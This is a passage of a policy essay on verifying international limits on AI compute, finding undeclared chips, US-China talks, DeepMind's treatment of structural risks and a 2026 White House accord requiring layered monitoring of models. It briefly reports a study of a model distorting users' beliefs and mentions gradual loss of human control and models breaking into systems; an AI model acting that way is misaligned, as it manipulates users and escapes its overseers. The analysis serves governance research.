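| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' records; power monitoring; recognising AI training at cooperative sites; physical inspection; export controls |
| Near term | Location checks by signal delay; chip registries; identity checks on cloud customers |
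| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; proof of training; trusted execution environments that report on AI work; remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically; networking limits built into chips |

A deployable method may still be unreliable against someone determined to cheat. For example, software that recognises AI training has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to fool it.

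The mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the chips would be widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then chip production may be less concentrated, which would make the mechanisms harder to require.

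### The surveillance objection

Governments could misuse many of these tools. Scher lists ways to verify limits on research, including monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detectors, and classifiers that examine everything people send to an AI model. Scher warns that, without good safeguards, governments could use such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Ansari also objects on grounds of sovereignty, because whoever controls a remote off-switch for AI chips has power over every country that imports them. At present, the United States would hold most of that power.

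Several designs try to limit what a verifier learns. A hash reveals almost nothing about the weights behind it, and a neutral cluster can report only whether a segment passed. A Lawfare article on privacy-preserving computation describes the general idea. One side runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can confirm that the right code ran on the right data. Scher suggests reviewing a lab's code in a similar way, with an AI system that passes on possible violations and keeps the rest private. A location check reveals only a rough position. Another proposal would require approval from all or most of a group of governments to use an off-switch, so that no one country controls it.

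These designs protect a lab's secrets better than they protect the public, because they limit what an inspector can see when answering a question but not which questions a government may ask. A classifier that can search private conversations for forbidden AI research without showing them to anybody can also search them for forbidden political opinions. Preventing that requires legal limits on who can change the rules.

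The objection also grows stronger as compute thresholds fall. A rule for sites with 10,000 AI chips affects few organisations. But one draft agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would require monitoring of anything above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which a university department could obtain.

### Finding undeclared chips

The third task is to find chips that never entered the system. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly enough to power 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips. These sites need cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt figure rests on their analysis alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

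At the 40% utilisation in the worked example, 10,000 H100s would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller sites.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10 months | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 10 months |

A site too small for satellites to find reliably might take most of a year to exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a month to exceed a cap of 10²⁴, which one of the eight proposals recommends. A cap meant to prevent a particular ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

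As the limit gets lower, detection fails before the other two tasks. Inspectors can check declared chips in much the same way at any limit, and a registry starts with newly made chips. But a search for undeclared chips has to distinguish data centres from whatever resembles them, and small ones resemble many ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

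They also report how much of the world's hardware researchers have found from public sources. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and located those holding 15% of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips, although nothing suggests that anyone has done so. They do not think outsiders could rule out that a state had deliberately hidden a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

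Good chip tracking would reduce this problem. Once every new chip goes into a registry, inspectors only have to search for chips made before the agreement began, and those gradually become outdated.

### Checking limits on research

A cap on compute does little to stop people from discovering better algorithms, so some proposals would also restrict research, which is harder to verify. A study cited by Scher found that about half of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less compute than eight H100s provide. That is around 10²¹ FLOP in total, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

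A ban might still slow research, for two reasons. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which are easier to notice. The number of people who can advance the field is also small, probably in the tens of thousands, and most people would avoid work that had become a crime.

Scher lists 28 measures for checking or supporting such a ban. The most promising ways to uncover secret projects are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The US financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared labs, Scher favours automated review of their code and of how they use their models. Inspectors could also examine large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but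 it could not then use the algorithm on the big monitored clusters without revealing it.

Automating AI research makes secret projects harder to detect. A secret project today needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it, but once AI systems can do the research themselves, it will need only the chips and a capable model. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest challenge, and is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

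### The United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to check anything. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session planned for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The dialogue would include sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. An incident channel could help if an AI system caused an accident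 that looked like an attack, but neither government could use it to check how much compute the other was using.

In November, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side has explained how this would work. The same month, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. This makes chip tracking awkward to propose, since a location check that supports a treaty can enforce American export controls just as well.

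*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could work together on verification, and examines how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. "Humans stay in control" is hard to check, but an inspector would at least know what to look for if the claim were "no training run at these sites exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP". The paper discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, the first would include inspectors and auditors, the second training transcripts, and the third network taps or trusted execution environments. Oversight could start soonest, since physical inspection is the only one of Ansari's verification mechanisms that is ready now, but each country would have to let inspectors from the other country or a neutral body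 into its data centres.

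## Can labs leave structural risks to policymakers?

DeepMind's safety plan contains the most explicit case for keeping structural risks out of a lab's technical work. In it, Shah and colleagues sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks, but address only the first two. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them unlikely. They call structural risks serious but leave them out for other reasons.

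Structural risks are a much broader category than the other kinds of risk, and each one often needs its own approach. A filter that blocks dangerous requests works against many kinds of misuse, but a remedy for mass unemployment would do nothing about an arms race. Developers also lack the means to address structural risks, because the remedies often require new norms or institutions. And people may disagree about what would count as a solution, which is a question for political debate.

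Suppose a lab decides that its AI companion is drawing people away from their friends, and makes it less absorbing. Users who dislike the change can switch to a competitor's companion, so the total time people spend with companions may hardly fall. The lab could ask for a rule that also binds its competitors, but then somebody would have to decide how much time adults may spend talking to a machine, and few people would want a company's engineers to decide that. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a similar argument about a gradual loss of human control. Because no single agent or event would cause that loss, much of the work of managing it would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's economic needs.

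Allan Dafoe co-wrote both the DeepMind plan and the 2019 article on structural risk, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks to "future work" without saying who should do it, but they do not claim that labs have no responsibility for them. They hope their plan will help build agreement on safety standards and so prevent a race to the bottom, which is itself a structural risk.

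They also concede that much of their technical work will be useful against structural risks. If developers can train a model towards any target, governments can regulate models with "fuzzy specifications", which are rules that can't be reduced to an exact test. For example, a law might forbid AI companions from encouraging dependence. A lab with good alignment methods could train a model to comply even though dependence has no precise definition.

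But this only helps once a government knows what to require. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made those systems depend on people. They stress that this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a small group using AI to seize power, because an aligned system serves whoever controls it. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, but still regard good governance as essential.

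The plan's assumptions about time are also hard to reconcile. Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as slow enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. But they also find it plausible that AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks by 2030, and that automated research will then speed up progress until people have very little time to react. New institutions usually take years to build, so if progress does speed up like that, leaving structural risks to institutions that do not yet exist looks much less safe.

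### Who should do the technical work

Even if policymakers make all the decisions, someone has to build the measurement tools and supply the data. The most modest view of the labs' role is that they owe outsiders access. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside labs is close to this view. The view is compatible with all of DeepMind's argument, since a lab may be the wrong party to decide how much inequality is acceptable and still be the only one that knows what its customers use its model for. Reuel and colleagues list outside access to models and user logs among their open problems, but take no position on what labs owe.

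Other researchers want AI developers to study structural risks directly. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger examined how 29 AI research directions bear on existential risk. One of their concerns is "multi-multi alignment", which means getting many AI systems to serve many people and organisations at once. Shah and colleagues write that they would class most harms from multi-multi alignment failures as structural risks, so this agenda covers much of what DeepMind left out.

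Critch's reason for this emphasis is that companies mostly use research on the reliability of single systems to deploy them sooner. In ratings that Critch admitted were entirely subjective, research on teaching AI systems people's preferences got 1 out of 10 for helping with existential safety. If Critch is right, a lab that works only on misuse and misalignment may bring structural problems closer. But that does not make the lab the best place to solve them. In 2023 Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that gradually stop serving human needs, and wrote that preventing it would depend on regulatory foresight and coordination.

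Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems working for human ends. They want it to draw on economics, political science, anthropology and several other fields, most of which are stronger in universities than in AI labs. They do not assign the work to labs, but they give a reason not to leave the problem entirely to governments. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to consider their interests to some extent. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone out of AI-generated wealth, the citizens depend on the state instead. This solves the economic problem but worsens the political one, because the state has less reason to consider their interests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological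 progress, so the urgency of this research depends partly on that assumption.

The case for independent bodies starts from labs' conflict of interest. A lab that measured how many workers its products displaced might be gathering evidence for a tax on itself. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers called for legal protection for outsiders who test AI models. They argued that labs' own access programmes cannot replace independent research, partly because those programmes are not independent of corporate incentives.

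Kapoor has since co-founded STABL, a non-profit that will study AI's progress and its effects on society. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes an early test in which AI agents attempted open-ended research and expert reviewers rejected their papers. Outsiders can run a test like that with ordinary access to the models, but they would need data from the labs or from companies to learn how many companies let the same agents approve loans or dismiss staff.

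### What only labs hold

Usage logs are labs' most valuable resource for this purpose. They record what people ask for and how the model responds, and labs already scan them for signs of misuse. Several of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose would use such records, including how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how deep people's relationships with AI have become.

Labs have begun to publish studies of their logs. Anthropic's Economic Index, released since February 2025, shows the kinds of work people use its Claude models for. In September 2025, OpenAI and outside economists published a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that about 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work.

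In January 2026 Anthropic researchers, working with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe risk of this, but users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. These findings required access to the conversation logs. If the ratings pattern holds for other models, a lab that trains for user approval will be under pressure to make the problem worse, and so will its competitors.

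In December 2025, some DeepMind researchers also returned to the subject. They considered how general intelligence might emerge from many less capable agents that trade skills, and proposed monitored markets for such agents. So all three labs have published work relevant to structural risks since DeepMind's plan came out, and some of the work from DeepMind and Anthropic addresses those risks directly.

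But each lab sees only its own customers and chooses which questions to ask. The published studies give totals that outsiders cannot check against the conversations. Handing the logs to a government would create a surveillance problem worse than some of the risks it was meant to measure. A better arrangement might let approved researchers send the same questions to every lab and get back only totals. Reuel and colleagues treat providing this kind of access without an unacceptable loss of privacy as an unsolved technical problem.

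Model internals, the numbers and computations inside a model, matter less for structural risks than for misalignment. Shah and colleagues explain that misalignment is a property of the model, so in principle an examiner can find it by studying the model alone, but for structural risks the examiner has to look at the setting in which people use the model. Internals could still help, for example by showing whether a popular assistant has a hidden political slant.

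Training records show how much compute a lab used. Combined with the lab's schedules and test reports, they could also show whether it cut safety testing to release a model sooner. Labs share only parts of these records with regulators, such as the compute notifications sent to the European Commission. They also let government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, but those institutes mostly look for dangerous abilities and have little reason to ask whether the lab was in a hurry.

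### DeepMind's list of structural risks

Shah and colleagues give examples of structural risks to individuals, society and the world. The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on what the measurement and verification tools described so far can do.

| Structural risk | How much could the tools help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI companions distract people from other relationships | Somewhat | Logs can show heavy use and signs of dependence, but not how much is too much |
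| People lose their sense of achievement as AI does their work | Barely | Surveys would reveal more than any record a lab keeps |
| People no longer know which information to trust | Somewhat | Watermarks could label some AI output if they survived deliberate removal |
| Humanity gradually loses control of politics and the economy | Somewhat | Logs and company records could track which decisions people hand over, but the tools set no limit |
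| Inequality grows | A little | Compute accounts show which companies are gaining capacity, while sharing the gains is a matter for tax and competition law |
| AI surveillance makes dictatorships more stable | Barely | The government that would have to allow the checks is the one doing the surveillance |
| Reliance on the same AI assistant locks in one set of values | Somewhat | Provenance tests can show how many products share a parent, and logs how often people ask for moral advice |
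| AI shifts the balance of power between countries | A good deal, for large training runs | Chip registries and inspections bear on who can build the most capable models, but not on who launched a deniable attack |
| AI systems may be conscious, which would raise questions about their treatment | Barely | Nobody has an agreed test for consciousness |

Of the listed risks, verification is central only to the balance of power. For most of the others, the tools would just help people see what is happening. Verification is best suited to a structural risk that isn't on the list, a race between developers, although Shah and colleagues mention it elsewhere when they warn about competitive pressure. A lab could therefore support every proposed verification scheme and still do little about most of the problems that DeepMind left to future work.

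### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess the monitoring, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

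The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

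The risks named in the accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in ways nobody intended. In DeepMind's terms, these are mostly misuse and misalignment. The commitments don't cover jobs, inequality, people's dependence on AI or the speed of the race. An auditor could do everything the accord describes without asking whether a company had shortened its testing because a competitor was about to release a model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same meeting, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

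Even so, the accord might ease one structural problem. A company that hires auditors on its own bears a cost that its competitors avoid, but six companies with the same deadline all bear it. They have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord leaves open whether the measures could become law. The companies could one day use those meetings to discuss a limit on training runs or on automated AI research. For now, each company hires its own auditor, so it gets no independent evidence about the other five unless the auditors' findings are shared.

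### Is politics the real bottleneck?

Some researchers doubt that better tools are what governments lack. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. They think that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would limit what controlling the few biggest developers could achieve.

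They use medicine as an example. If clinical trials take years, faster drug discovery will not bring cures much sooner, so they ask how to make the trials faster. The same reasoning applies to structural risks. A perfect count of displaced workers will not help those workers if the legislature cannot agree on what to do. The accord suggests that agreement is hard to get even where the technology is no obstacle. The White House did not need a new kind of chip to make outside audits compulsory, but it chose to make them voluntary.

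The history of nuclear test bans partly supports the common argument that reliable checks make agreement easier. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. By 1996, better detection had made a complete ban possible, and countries had negotiated one with a worldwide network of monitoring stations to support it. Yet the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Some senators doubted that the network would catch very small tests, but many also wanted to keep the option of testing.

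Similarly, better checks on AI will probably help most where people already want a limit, and there are signs that more people do. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow down AI. For job losses, AI companions or inequality, political choices matter more than better checks.

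The objection does not excuse labs from sharing what they know. Kapoor and colleagues themselves write that adapting to advanced AI will require evidence about its progress, spread and effects. A statistics office can survey companies about how much work they have handed over to AI, but the answers may take a year to collect and will depend on managers' memories. Labs could get much of this information from their own logs within weeks.
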